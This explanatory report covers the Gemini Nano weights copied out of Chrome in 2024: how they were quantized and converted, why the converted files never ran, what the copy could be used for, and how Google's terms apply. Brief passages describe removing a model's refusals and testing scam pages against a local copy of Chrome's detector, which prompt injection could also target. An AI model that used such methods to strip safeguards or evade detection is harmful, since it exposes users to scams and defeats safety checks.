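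| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.10 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| −0.31 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| −1.40 | −7.00 | −7 | −1.40 | 0.00 |

A format with a zero point might use the integers 0 to 15, with 8 representing zero. It would store the first weight as 12, which converts back to the same value, 0.2 × (12 − 8) = 0.80.

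The converter also has to match how the integers are packed, because computers read whole bytes and a byte holds two 4-bit integers. In the Gemma 4 example, the first integer goes in the lower half of the byte, and negative numbers use two's complement, which at 4 bits means adding 16 to them. The integers 4 and −2 become the bit patterns 0100 and 1110 and share the byte 11100100. The integers 0 and −7 share the byte 10010000. A converter that reads the halves in the wrong order gets −2, 4, −7, 0 instead of 4, −2, 0, −7. These are all plausible weights, and nothing in the file would reveal the mistake.

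No converter can correct the error in the last column of the table, because every original weight between 0.7 and 0.9 was stored as the integer 4. Both 0.82 and 0.71 are therefore converted back to 0.80.

A converted file is therefore much bigger than Chrome's without being more accurate. The four weights take up two bytes as 4-bit integers, eight bytes as 16-bit numbers and sixteen bytes as 32-bit numbers, and the recovered value of the first is 0.80 in each case. (Writing the product at 16 bits can round it once more, by a far smaller amount.)

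Converting weights doesn't always require expanding them. leok7v's *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* describes converting an open Gemma model to GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, by copying the stored integers exactly. This was possible because GGUF has number formats that match Google's, and only the scales lost a little precision.

### The three versions

The first conversion, QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors / model.safetensors*, is 13 GB. The Hugging Face thread about making a GGUF version had linked to it by 23 July 2024, about five weeks after wave-on-discord uploaded the original.

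The second version dates from about October 2024. QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2 / model.safetensors* is 6.49 GB, half the size of the first, and QuietImpostor added a tokenizer and a 216-byte configuration file. An 11.6 kB script called `convert.py` followed about a month later. Even a perfect conversion changes the bytes, so comparing hashes cannot link a converted file to Chrome's original. With the script, someone who has the original could convert it and compare the result with the published file.

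One change to V2 is labeled "Add PyTorch format metadata". PyTorch is the programming library that Transformers is mostly built on. The Hugging Face forum page *About the Models category* lists a later complaint about an error that appears when a Safetensors file does not state which library it is for. QuietImpostor was probably fixing the same problem.

The third, QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied-V2 / model.safetensors*, was online by 11 January 2025 and is 15.1 GB. Judging by its name, QuietImpostor had rearranged the V2 weights to look like a Gemma model, which Transformers and llama.cpp can run.

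Dividing each file's size by the bytes per number gives the number of weights. The bytes per number are inferred from the sizes.

| Version | Date | Size | Bytes per number | Numbers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | by 23 July 2024 | 13 GB | 4 | 3.25 billion |
| Safetensors-V2 | about October 2024 | 6.49 GB | 2 | 3.245 billion |
| Gemmafied-V2 | by 11 January 2025 | 15.1 GB | 4 | 3.78 billion |

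The first two results match the 3.25 billion parameters that Google published for Nano-2. This is partly circular, because the match is also a reason for choosing 4 and 2 bytes per number, but the alternatives fit badly. At 2 bytes per number, the 13 GB file would hold 6.5 billion weights, twice as many as the largest Nano that Google had described. At 4 bytes, V2 would hold 1.62 billion, a tenth fewer than Nano-1 has.

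### Which Chrome file each came from

The first conversion was almost certainly made from the 1.78 GB file that Chrome delivered in June 2024, which was the only Nano file known to have been on Hugging Face by July. With 3.25 billion weights, the file uses about 4.4 bits per weight (1.78 × 8 ÷ 3.25).

That size is plausible for a 4-bit model. The integers alone would need about 1.63 GB, leaving about 0.15 GB for scales, the tokenizer and anything stored at higher precision. Nano cannot have used the exact scheme in the Gemma 4 example throughout, because a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights would bring the file to 1.83 GB. Google may have used larger groups of weights for each scale. It may also have kept about a tenth of the weights at 8 bits, which would account for nearly all of the extra space.

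QuietImpostor's "V2" more likely refers to a second release of the model than to a second attempt at the same file. In *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin*, dejanseo posted a 3.17 GB file from Chrome that was online by 25 November 2024, having already named the 1.78 GB file "v1". The model type in QuietImpostor's V2 is also `gemini_nano_v2`. Petrovic found a weights file of about 3 GB in Chrome Dev too, so Chrome did move to a larger file at some point.

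If the 3.17 GB file was the source, it had about 7.8 bits per weight, which suggests Google had switched most of the model from 4-bit to 8-bit storage. With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the scale in the worked example would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.011, and the weight of 0.82 would be restored as 0.816 instead of 0.80. V2 would then be a closer copy of Google's original weights than the first conversion, even though it is half the size.

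The size of the converted weights, 13 GB, is better evidence than V2 that the model people copied in June was Nano-2, because V2 may describe a later release.

### The extra 2.1 GB

Gemmafied-V2 would be about 13 GB if it held only the V2 weights at 4 bytes each. It is 2.1 GB larger, which amounts to about 530 million extra numbers.

A second copy of the embedding table could explain this. A language model uses a table at the start to turn tokens into numbers, and a table at the end to turn its result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Many models use the same table for both, and a converter can easily write it to the file twice. Google's first Gemma models have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. If Nano's vocabulary is the same size and each row of the table has 2,048 numbers, a common width, one table has 524 million numbers and takes up 2.10 GB at 4 bytes each.

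The fit is close, but this is still a guess, because Google has not published the width of Nano's table and 2,048 was chosen partly to fit the gap. Gemma uses one table for both jobs, so a file in Gemma's format would not have needed the second copy. QuietImpostor could also have padded some arrays with zeros to match the shapes that Gemma's code expects.

### Why the converted files did not run

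In *Error when running*, Dev68 described trying to load the first conversion in Transformers with two lines of code. QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors* page dates the attempt to about 24 November 2024. Transformers stopped with an error because the configuration file gave the model type as `gemini`, which the library didn't have. The reply in the thread called this expected, since Transformers lacked the code to run Nano, and said that plans to get it working "haven't gotten far".

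Transformers contains separate code for every architecture it supports. A model's configuration file specifies which code to use and the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers. Dev68's file specified code that nobody had written. Someone in the thread suggested WebGPU, but WebGPU is only a way to do arithmetic quickly and doesn't define which arithmetic a model needs. The next reply noted that somebody would still have to write Nano's code, but for the JavaScript version of the library.

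The request for a GGUF version failed for the same reason. In *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, Johntaber asked mradermacher, a user who converts models on request, to make one from V2, and suggested it might be the best small model. mradermacher agreed at once, then found that the configuration file did not name an architecture and looked "suspiciously empty". mradermacher was told that these were only the model files and that "the code to run the model doesn't exist yet". mradermacher closed the request, which had been posted by 25 January 2025.

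QuietImpostor probably borrowed V2's configuration file from Xenova, the Hugging Face employee whose "gemini-nano" repository has no weights. Xenova had published a tokenizer and a 208-byte configuration file in about July 2024. All four tokenizer files in V2 are the same size as Xenova's. V2's configuration file is eight bytes longer, which is the difference in length between its model type, `gemini_nano_v2`, and Xenova's, `gemini`. QuietImpostor seems to have changed little besides that name. A file that short can't fully describe the architecture, and Xenova may never have meant it to run the model. Xenova (2024) had written about using Nano through Chrome's own experimental interface, where Chrome does the computing.

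ChromeML and MediaPipe contained code to run Nano, but only in compiled form. The people converting the weights had no readable version they could adapt. Petrovic described the model definition as "a secret" in 2025.

One user in the GGUF thread asked what stopped them from writing the code themselves, now that they had the weights in Safetensors. Another answered that it would be very hard. The shapes of the arrays show how wide the model is, and counting the repeated sets shows how many layers it has. But a 2,048-wide matrix can serve either eight attention heads (parallel units that relate each token to earlier ones) of 256 numbers each or sixteen of 128. The shapes also don't show which mathematical function the model applies between two matrices, or how it keeps track of word order. A wrong guess about any of these can produce a program that runs but outputs nonsense.

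Programmers normally catch such mistakes by comparing the new version with the original. *model conversion*, a guide from the llama.cpp project, describes a cycle of inspecting the original model, converting it and changing llama.cpp, followed by a check that both versions produce the same logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. The people working on Nano could run the original in MediaPipe, but Google's sample page displayed only the finished text. They could tell that their version was wrong, but not which layer had caused the error.

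### Treating the model as a Gemma

Gemmafied-V2 looks like an attempt to avoid writing new code. If Nano's calculations were the same as Gemma's, renaming the arrays and changing the model type would have been enough. The idea was reasonable because MediaPipe officially supported Gemma and could also run Nano.

There is no sign that the conversion worked. QuietImpostor's file contains the weights and 2.1 GB of something else, labeled as Gemma, but this doesn't show that the model produced sensible text. The reply that the code did not exist may have come before or after QuietImpostor uploaded the file, so it doesn't settle the question either. Nobody in Dev68's thread reported getting the model to run. QuietImpostor's later uploads include a fine-tuned version of a Gemma model that Transformers already supports, which the hosting company Featherless lists as *Gemma 3 4b it Opusfied* (2026).

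Google's labels suggest that the Gemini Nano and Gemma families differed. The blog post *theres a small army of on device models coming to chrome* reproduces a list of model types in which names such as `GEMINI_XS_FA1` and `GEMINI2_NANOV2_CAUSAL_700M` appear separately from `GEMMA2_7B`. MediaPipe's conversion tool requires such a label. For example, a developer's script in the forum thread *Help converting tflite models with mediapipe* sets the model type to `GEMMA_2B`. MediaPipe therefore probably ran Nano because it had unadvertised support for Nano's type, not because it treated the model as a Gemma. But types with different names can still share most of their code, so a Gemma conversion may have needed only a few changes that nobody identified.

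Google has since released the source code of LiteRT-LM, the engine that runs Nano in Chrome. Google presents it as a base that developers can customize for open-weight models. Anyone who returns to the problem can now study code that QuietImpostor didn't have in 2024, but no one has publicly reported using it to finish the conversion.

### The same problem with Gemma 3n

A year after the first copies of Nano appeared, developers met the same obstacle with Gemma 3n, a model that Google was giving away. Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) introduced it on 20 May in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* as an open model with a new architecture, intended for phones and laptops. At first Google released it only in a compiled form for its own on-device software. In *Access Gemma on Hugging Face*, the notice on the preview's download page, Google promised versions for the open-source community within weeks.

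A programmer called antimatter15 found that the downloaded `.task` file was a ZIP archive of compiled TFLite parts, according to SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, a summary of the project. The programmer used a TFLite reader to list the low-level operations in those parts, then used the language models Claude and Gemini to interpret the list and draft equivalent PyTorch code.

This revealed much of the design. Gemma 3n gives each layer its own embedding table and loads only the current token's entries from storage, which halves the memory needed to run the model. It also uses "low-rank" blocks, which replace one large matrix with two narrow ones. For example, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million numbers, while two 2,048 by 64 matrices have 262,144 in total, a sixteenth as many. antimatter15 found about the same saving. The compiled model used identical weights for its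 first and last tables, and this kind of duplication may have inflated the size of Gemmafied-V2. *gemma 3n*, an independent guide, lists both the per-layer tables and the low-rank blocks among the model's features.

Even so, antimatter15 did not produce a working program. The code was a draft, the analysis of the image-processing parts was less detailed, and the project's notes included a request for help building a version that ran.

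antimatter15 probably had more to go on than QuietImpostor. The Gemma 3n files spelled out the model's operations one by one. MediaPipe's older conversion tool asks for a model type, which suggests that the calculations were in MediaPipe and that the file mainly supplied the numbers. If Google made Nano's June 2024 file in the same way, a TFLite reader would have shown QuietImpostor the arrays and little of what to do with them.

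Google removed the obstacle for Gemma 3n itself. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) announced the full release on 26 June, 37 days after the preview. The same day, Hugging Face published an example that uses a few lines of Transformers code to load the model and have it describe a picture. llama.cpp also supported the model.

The release may also make later versions of Nano easier to convert. A post in the forum thread *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?* quotes Google as saying that the architecture "also powers the next generation of Gemini Nano". Someone who copies one of those versions from Chrome could start from Gemma 3n's public code, although Google may have changed some details. Google has released no equivalent for the 2024 Nano, which has an older design.

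## What the copied model could and could not be used for

Nobody published working code for the converted weights, so anyone who wanted to use the copied Nano had to run Chrome's original file in MediaPipe. MediaPipe takes a prompt and returns text, which is enough to chat with the model, but fine-tuning it or studying how it works requires access to the model's intermediate calculations. The file also lacked several things that Chrome supplied separately. Google was already giving away similar models without these problems.

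### Running it offline

Nano could already run offline in Chrome, so users did not need the copy for that. In June 2024, Android Authority loaded a chat page in Chrome Canary, disconnected the computer and still got replies. The MediaPipe setup was less suited to offline use, because the sample page in *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* fetches MediaPipe's code from a public server. A user would have had to save that code locally before working offline.

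The copy did not depend on Chrome's settings or updates, and it could also work in browsers that lack ChromeML. Linux distributions, for example, build Chromium without that closed Google library, and according to *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, the built-in model is unavailable in those packages on any hardware. MediaPipe has its own code for running a model, so the copied file should work there if the browser supports WebGPU. It is unknown how many people ran it this way. The card explains the setup but gives no sample replies or speeds.

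The early reports on Nano's quality come from people who used it through Chrome, and most of them were impressed by its speed. Android Authority's reviewer ran it on a mid-range desktop with an Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti graphics card and got replies nearly as fast as in a widely shared Twitter demo run on a much more powerful Mac. The same desktop could already run Meta's larger Llama 3 at about 50 tokens per second, so the reviewer thought Nano's main advantage was that it needed only about 2 GB of memory and would run on more computers.

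With the temperature set to 0, Browsertech Digest got Nano to write JavaScript for simple tasks, such as finding the square root of 188. Nano tended to wrap the code in Markdown even when the prompt asked only for code, so a program would have to remove the formatting before running the code. Nano's lists of large cities, former presidents and Shakespeare plays were in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Browsertech Digest admitted picking some of the better examples.

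Long answers caused more trouble. JSON is invalid without its closing bracket, so a program could not use a truncated list even if every item in it was correct. Android Authority got no reply to open-ended prompts such as "History of Android". The graphics processor ran at up to 90% of capacity for several seconds and then stopped. Single-paragraph answers worked, and the reviewer suspected a bug in the chat page.

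It is unclear whether these failures would also have occurred in MediaPipe. If Chrome's experimental interface caused them, running the copy in MediaPipe would have avoided them, but MediaPipe has its own length limit. The limit suggested in the sample code is 512 tokens for the prompt and reply together, half of Chrome's default context window, though a user could raise it. Browsertech Digest also encountered outright fabrication, though less often, and that would have occurred in any software running the same weights.

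Chrome and MediaPipe may also have passed prompts to the model differently. Developers usually train a model to follow instructions using markers that show where the user's request begins and ends, and the model follows instructions less reliably without those markers. The MediaPipe sample page sends the text exactly as typed. If Chrome added markers, the copied model would have behaved more like a base model in MediaPipe than in Chrome. This could explain why PromptLayer's summary of wave-on-discord's upload describes a base model with some instruction tuning.

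None of these early reports was a systematic test. In the harshest one, a commenter on Xenova's July 2024 post about Nano called the model "rubbish" and recommended Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, without describing any comparison.

### Adapters, filters and updates

Google did not expect the base model to do every task well by itself. For some tasks, Google trains a LoRA adapter, which Chrome combines with the base model when a feature needs it. `weights.bin` contained only the base model.

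Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying an input, `x`, by a large matrix of weights, `W`. An adapter leaves `W` alone and adds a correction that comes from two narrow matrices, `A` and `B`:

```
output = W·x + B·(A·x)
```

If `W` is 2,048 by 2,048, `A` is 16 by 2,048 and `B` is 2,048 by 16, then `A` and `B` together have only 1.6% as many numbers as `W`. Training changes only `A` and `B`, so it is faster and takes less computation than adjusting the whole model. Google's *Enhancing Gemini Nano* (2025) says that training as few as 2% of the original number of parameters can make a significant difference.

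The same post reports two tests of an adapter for Chrome's Summarizer API, which turns a text into a headline, a "tl;dr" (a very short summary), a list of key points or a teaser. In the first test, Google ran the model with and without the adapter on 970 articles and 1,091 samples of chat logs, and software checked the results for formatting errors, such as more than three bullets in a short list of key points. In the second, on 500 articles and 500 chat logs, the larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the summaries on qualities such as factuality, coverage and clarity.

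| Summary type | Format errors, articles (base → adapter) | Format errors, chat logs (base → adapter) | Gemini's rating, short article summaries (base → adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 13.5% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 0.2% | 74.7% → 89.1% |
| Tl;dr | 41.1% → 4.6% | 22.9% → 0.2% | 55.8% → 89.5% |
| Key points | 12.6% → 6.4% | 4.4% → 0.1% | 71.0% → 89.2% |
| Teaser | 51.2% → 6.7% | 29.6% → 3.5% | 53.5% → 87.1% |

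Without the adapter, about half of the article teasers broke the formatting rules. In one of Google's examples, the prompt asked for a single enticing sentence about ratatouille. The base model wrote four sentences, and the model with the adapter wrote one.

Google calls the figures in the last column win rates, but the two figures in each row add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. They seem to be the shares of summaries that scored above a threshold. The grading also covered format, so the last column may partly reflect the same improvement as the error counts.

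The scores from the grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also depended on the order of the summaries. For medium-length key points, the base model scored 76% when its summary came second and 65% when it came first. Google averaged the scores from the two orders, and the adapter still led by more than 14 points. Google reported no human ratings and did not say which version of Nano it had used. A post from May 2025 probably describes a newer version than the file people copied in June 2024, so the figures are a rough guide to what the copy lacked for this one task.

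At least one adapter got out when wave-on-discord posted a 119 MB file called `adaptation_weights.bin` in *gemini-nano-adapter* in about June 2024. If the file stores each parameter in 16 bits, it contains about 60 million parameters. That is 1.8% of the number in Nano-2, close to Google's figure of 2%. The adapter's configuration file is 3.38 kB, more than ten times the size of the one in wave-on-discord's copy of the base model, so it may contain a prompt template. The listing does not give the adapter's purpose. "Help me write" is a plausible guess, since Chrome already offered that feature and Google had said it fine-tuned Nano. The 58-byte README is too short to explain how to combine the adapter with the base model, and nobody is known to have done so outside Chrome.

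Someone who kept the June 2024 file could not just add Google's later adapters to it, because each adapter corrects the particular weights it was trained on. Kenji Baheux, a Chrome product manager, raised this problem in the forum thread *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, where he asked developers how much notice they would need to retrain their own adapters whenever Google updated a shared model. A copy of the model folder might not include the current adapters either. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that Chrome downloads an adapter only when a website uses a feature that depends on it, such as the Proofreader API.

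Safety filters can also run outside the model, usually as a separate program or a small second model that checks the prompt, the reply or both. Sherwood and Lee list such filters among the things AICore provides with Nano on Android. Copying `weights.bin` would not have copied any filter that Chrome applied, so the copy had only the safety behavior that Google had trained into the model.

The copy also did not receive updates. Google releases new versions of Nano regularly, and Chrome checks for them at startup, but the file on Hugging Face still has whatever faults it had in June 2024.

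### Fine-tuning, removing refusals and studying the model

For Nano, the chance to change the weights remained theoretical.

Training software runs a model on an example, measures the error in its output, then works backward through the calculations to find how a small change to each weight would affect that error. MediaPipe only runs the model forward, so a programmer would have needed a readable version of Nano's architecture to train it, and nobody had managed to write one.

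Quantization was a smaller obstacle to fine-tuning. A 4-bit weight can change only in large steps, but training makes many tiny adjustments. A programmer could avoid this problem by using QuietImpostor's converted weights, which are ordinary decimal numbers, or by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training a LoRA adapter at higher precision. Both methods require code that can run the model. There is no known fine-tuned version of the copy.

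Removing refusals depends on the same code. Someone with a model's weights can train it further on examples in which it complies, or find and alter the part of its internal activity that leads it to refuse. None of the known uploads of Nano is described as having had either treatment. A model with only light instruction tuning may refuse little anyway, and no published test shows how often the copied model refused. People who wanted a small model without refusals could already find altered versions of open-weight models on Hugging Face.

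Researchers could study the model to some extent without running it, since the names and shapes of its arrays reveal something about its design. They could also have compared the two releases that dejanseo posted. No detailed analysis of this kind seems to have appeared.

To study how a language model arrives at its answers, researchers record the values that pass between its layers while it reads a prompt, and often change some of them to see how this affects the output. MediaPipe does not expose these values, so the copied file was not much more useful for this research than Nano running in Chrome.

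### Building a product

A developer could have put the copied file on a web server and had a page load it through MediaPipe, as Google recommended for Gemma. Each new visitor would have had to download 1.78 GB, which takes almost two and a half minutes at 100 megabits per second. The developer would also have had no license for the model, which the next section discusses. No known product uses the copy, but a company using it would have had good reason not to disclose it.

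The copy stayed the same when Chrome updated its own model, and some developers wanted a model that didn't change. In the Chrome forum thread, Thomas Steiner of Google said the model was an implementation detail that should not matter to developers, since the browser would choose the best one for the task. Cuyler Stuwe, who builds applications on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, strongly disagreed. Stuwe tests each application against a specific dated version of a model, because any change of model could break the application, and argued that hidden updates would keep developers from using built-in AI for anything beyond demos. Scott Fortmann-Roe replied that the alternatives were to freeze the model's quality or to make users download several multi-gigabyte files.

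The copied file would never change, so it would have solved Stuwe's problem, but any open-weight model that a developer downloads and hosts also stays the same. Baheux similarly said of fine-tuned models that some products might be valuable enough to users to justify their own large download, if the model's terms allowed it.

Developers who wanted Nano specifically could get it through Chrome, at first for experiments and later for finished products. The stable version of the Prompt API accepts input other than text, and it has a structured output feature that Google says produces reliable JSON, which was one of the weak points in June 2024. A page running the old copy through MediaPipe has neither improvement.

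### Testing text against Chrome's scam detection

Chrome also uses Nano for security, to help judge web pages. Someone with the copied weights can run the model and see how it responds to different pages, which might be useful even if the model writes poorly.

*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes the scam detection feature that Google launched with Chrome 137 in May 2025. Tech support scams use fake virus warnings to persuade people to pay for useless services or hand over control of their computers. When a page does something typical of these scams, such as asking to lock the keyboard, Chrome gives Nano the page's text and asks what the page is for. Chrome then sends the model's answer to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, which combines it with other information about the site and makes the final decision. Chrome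 sends these answers to Google only for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection.

Running Nano on the user's computer can help Google detect malicious sites that its automated crawlers miss. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may disappear before a crawler visits it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and real visitors the scam, but a model in the browser processes the page the visitor sees.

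Petrovic had published an approximate reading of the prompt in January 2025, a few months before the launch. It came from a configuration file that Chrome stores separately from the weights, so a person with only `weights.bin` would not have had it. The prompt describes the model as a scanner of web page text. It instructs the model to identify the brand the page represents, describe the page's purpose in one sentence without revealing personal data, and return both answers as JSON.

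Petrovic wrote that an on-device classifier then decides whether the page is trustworthy. Bawa and colleagues wrote that Safe Browsing makes that decision. Their account of the feature as launched is better because they work on Chrome's security, but the design could have changed between January and May.

When a detector runs on a company's server, the company can count, log or block every request an attacker sends to test it. Someone with a local copy can test as often as they like without the company knowing, and can keep whatever gets through. Security engineers assume that attackers will learn to get around a detector they can run themselves. However, Nano supplies only part of the evidence, and an attacker with the weights cannot see how Safe Browsing uses that evidence. Bawa and colleagues also mention work with researchers on other possible weaknesses, including prompt injection, in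 which a page contains text meant to give the model new instructions.

The copies on Hugging Face probably added very little to this risk. They date from 2024, and a page that misleads an old version of Nano may not mislead the current one. An attacker could get the current version by installing Chrome. Nobody is known to have used the copied file to prepare a scam page.

Petrovic's interest was in marketing. In the post, Petrovic asks what Gemini "thinks" about a company's brand and demonstrates with a model that identifies Petrovic's firm, Dejan, from the text of a web page. By then, dejanseo, apparently the firm's Hugging Face account, had posted two releases of Nano's weights. But Petrovic used Gemma for the demonstration, and considered it about as capable as Nano.

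### Open-weight alternatives

Gemma was already the obvious substitute in June 2024, since it worked in MediaPipe and its terms permitted commercial use within limits. On 31 July 2024, about six weeks after wave-on-discord's upload, Google released Gemma 2 2B, an improved model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Transformers and llama.cpp could both run it, so people could fine-tune or convert it without first working out its design. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying the internal activity of Gemma 2 models, whereas Nano's weights came without such tools.

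It is hard to say whether Gemma 2 2B was better than the copied Nano. Google's 2023 report on the Gemini models includes benchmark scores for Nano-2, but Google modified the model for Chrome, and nobody is known to have run standard benchmarks on the copied file. Nano-2 had about a quarter more parameters and may well have been better at some tasks. For most purposes, it would have had to be much better to justify using a model that users could not legally build on or retrain.

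Gemma 3n, released in June 2025, made it much less likely that the copied Nano model had a quality advantage. Sanseviero and Ballantyne describe two sizes, E2B and E4B, with five and eight billion parameters, which can run in as little as 2 GB and 3 GB of memory. Both accept images, audio and video as well as text. E4B was the first model with fewer than ten billion parameters to score over 1,300 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Nano has no comparable published score, but the copied file was a year older, had fewer parameters and handled only text in the setups people described.

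Developers can have trouble running open models too. One developer in the Chrome forum tried Gemma 3n in MediaPipe two days after Google announced the preview and got a memory allocation error. But developers using open models can look for help from Google and the makers of tools that support them, while QuietImpostor had no documentation to consult.

By 2026, Google's Gemma 4 had clear advantages over the copied Nano. Google's *Gemma 4* page lists the license as Apache 2.0, an open-source license that lets people use, change and sell the model. The smaller E2B version is a 2.58 GB file, less than 1 GB larger than the copied Nano. It generates 160 tokens per second on the graphics processor of a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip, 48 on a Windows laptop with an Intel Lunar Lake processor, and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Google also provides the commands for converting a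 fine-tuned Gemma 4 from Safetensors into its on-device format.

Gemma 4 is now a better way to learn about Google's current built-in models than the June 2024 file. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) tells Android developers that code they write for Gemma 4 will work on phones with Gemini Nano 4, and PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in Chrome Canary that runs the browser's built-in AI features on Gemma 4 itself. The June 2024 file is still the only source for the exact model that Chrome was delivering that month, which Chrome has since deleted from its users' computers.

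## What Google's terms allowed and forbade

In June 2024, Google's general Terms of Service did not mention Gemini Nano or model weights, but they forbade users to copy or distribute any part of Google's services or software. People who copied Nano out of Chrome and posted it online probably broke that rule. Google's legal options are less certain, because a contract binds only the people who accept it, and it is unsettled whether copyright or trade secret law covers a model's weights.

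### The terms in force during the copying

The relevant version of Google's general terms took effect on 22 May 2024 (Google, 2024), 25 days before wave-on-discord uploaded the earliest dated copy of the weights. Chrome is on Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*, which names the products those terms govern.

The software section of Google's terms gives each user a free, personal license to use Google's downloadable software as part of its services. Users may not "copy, modify, distribute, sell, or lease any part of our services or software". Open-source software is an exception if its license explicitly overrides Google's terms. Most of Chrome's source code is open, but the exception doesn't cover Nano. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026), the Chrome team's proposal to release the Prompt API to all websites, lists the language model as a dependency outside Chromium's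 open-source code.

Another section lists ways of abusing Google's services. One is to reverse engineer them, or the technology behind them, in order to get at trade secrets and other confidential know-how, and Google gives its machine learning models as an example of that technology. The ban has an exception for whatever is "allowed by applicable law". Google added this section in the May 2024 revision. In a summary of the changes for European and British users, Google (2024) said that a small number of people had not been respecting its rules and that it wanted to give more examples of abuse. The section took effect before any of the known copies appeared, so it was not a response to them.

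Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) had forbidden using the services they covered to develop machine learning models. From the same day, 22 May 2024, those terms applied only to business partners whose signed agreements mentioned them. Google's general terms contain a narrower rule against using AI-generated content from its services to develop such models. Training a new model on Nano's replies in Chrome would break that rule. Fine-tuning Nano itself on someone else's text would not, though it would still modify part of Google's services.

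### Copying, posting, converting and downloading

The general terms affect the people who handled the file in different ways, depending on what they did with it.

| Act | Ban on copying and distributing | Ban on reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file out of Chrome's folder | Probably a breach | Probably not a breach |
| Posting it on Hugging Face | Almost certainly a breach | Doubtful |
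| Converting it to Safetensors | Probably a breach | Arguable |
| Downloading someone else's copy | Arguable, if the person had accepted Google's terms | Probably not a breach |

The ban covers any part of Google's services as well as software, and a file that Chrome downloads to make its own features work fits well as part of those services. It therefore probably makes no difference that the terms do not define "software" and that an uploader could argue a file of numbers is data.

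Read literally, the ban would cover a routine backup of a Windows user's files, which could include the model folder. A court is unlikely to treat such a backup as a breach, and both US and EU law allow some backup copies of programs. Someone who copied `weights.bin` to run it in MediaPipe has a weaker defense, because Google licensed its software for use as part of its services.

Posting the file was the clearest breach of the terms. The license is personal and users cannot assign it to anyone else, so the uploaders could not give others permission to use the file.

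The ban on reverse engineering does not clearly cover what happened. Reverse engineering normally means taking a product apart to learn how it works, and copying a file involves very little of that. QuietImpostor's conversions come closer because they required working out how the file was organized. Google could argue that the names and shapes of the arrays are proprietary information about Nano's design. QuietImpostor could reply that the file format is public and that reading a file in such a format is not reverse engineering.

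Anyone who downloaded a copy from Hugging Face got it from a stranger rather than from Google, but Google could still argue that they had promised not to copy its software, wherever they found it. Under the current US terms, people agree by accessing or using Google's services, even if they are not signed in (Google, 2026), and nearly everyone who found the copies had probably used Chrome or Google Search. They could reply that the terms cover their use of Google's services, not a file on another company's website. Someone who had never accepted the terms would have only copyright and trade secret law to worry about.

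The terms are harder to apply because the uploaders used pseudonyms. The governing law and courts depend on where a user lives, and the uploaders' places of residence are not publicly known. For residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the law of their own country governs the terms, and they can bring disputes in their local courts. The current US version specifies California law and the courts of Santa Clara County. Google can also suspend or delete the account of someone who materially or repeatedly breaks the terms, but it would first have to identify the uploader's account.

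### Explicit bans on extracting weights

Google was already using much more specific language in its terms for the Gemini API, which lets developers send requests to larger Gemini models on Google's servers. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), effective 2 May 2024, barred developers from attempting to "extract or replicate the underlying models (e.g., parameter weights)", which describes the copying of Nano almost exactly. The ban applied whatever the person's purpose, and the sentence made no exception for extraction or replication that the law allows.

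The Gemini API terms probably did not apply to Nano in Chrome. They cover that API, a related tool called Google AI Studio, and other developer services that refer to the terms. Even a tester who had accepted them had done so for a different service. Most of Google's developer APIs have their own terms, according to Google's *List of services and service-specific additional terms*. The Prompt API is also a developer interface, but the guide to Chrome's preview program names only the rules in Google's prohibited use policy.

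Google used the same sentence for Nano on Android. Its *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service* (2024), last modified on 26 September 2024, governed an experimental program for Android developers. Participants could use Nano only for internal testing and development. They could not circumvent the service's technical restrictions or use it to develop competing models.

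Google broadened the wording in 2025, when it offered Nano to finished Android apps through ML Kit, its toolkit for adding machine learning to mobile apps. The *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), last modified on 14 May, forbids attempts to reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the service, including its data and weights.

Nothing in the documents supports the idea that Google was reacting to the copies from Chrome, though these dates could suggest it. The ban on extracting weights existed six weeks before the earliest dated upload, and the Android terms repeat it word for word, as companies often do with standard clauses. Google gives no reason for the broader wording in the ML Kit terms.

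Google's explicit bans covered the weights that were hardest to copy. The Gemini API's models stay on Google's servers, and Android kept Nano inside a system service. Chrome stored Nano's weights in an ordinary folder, and Google relied on its general terms to protect them.

### Chrome's terms since 2024

Google has not added a similar ban to the terms for Chrome. The additional terms for Chrome and ChromeOS don't mention AI models, although Google last modified them on 30 September 2025, several months after Chrome started using Nano to detect scams (Google, 2025). They apply to the compiled version of the browser, incorporate the general terms and give the location of the open-source licenses. The only rules they add for particular components are in a patent notice about AVC, a video format.

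This version seems to be the latest. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the document on 11 September 2026, and its *Provision record* (2026) still dates it to 30 September 2025. Google wrote this version 15 months after the copying, so it is not evidence of what Chrome's additional terms contained in June 2024.

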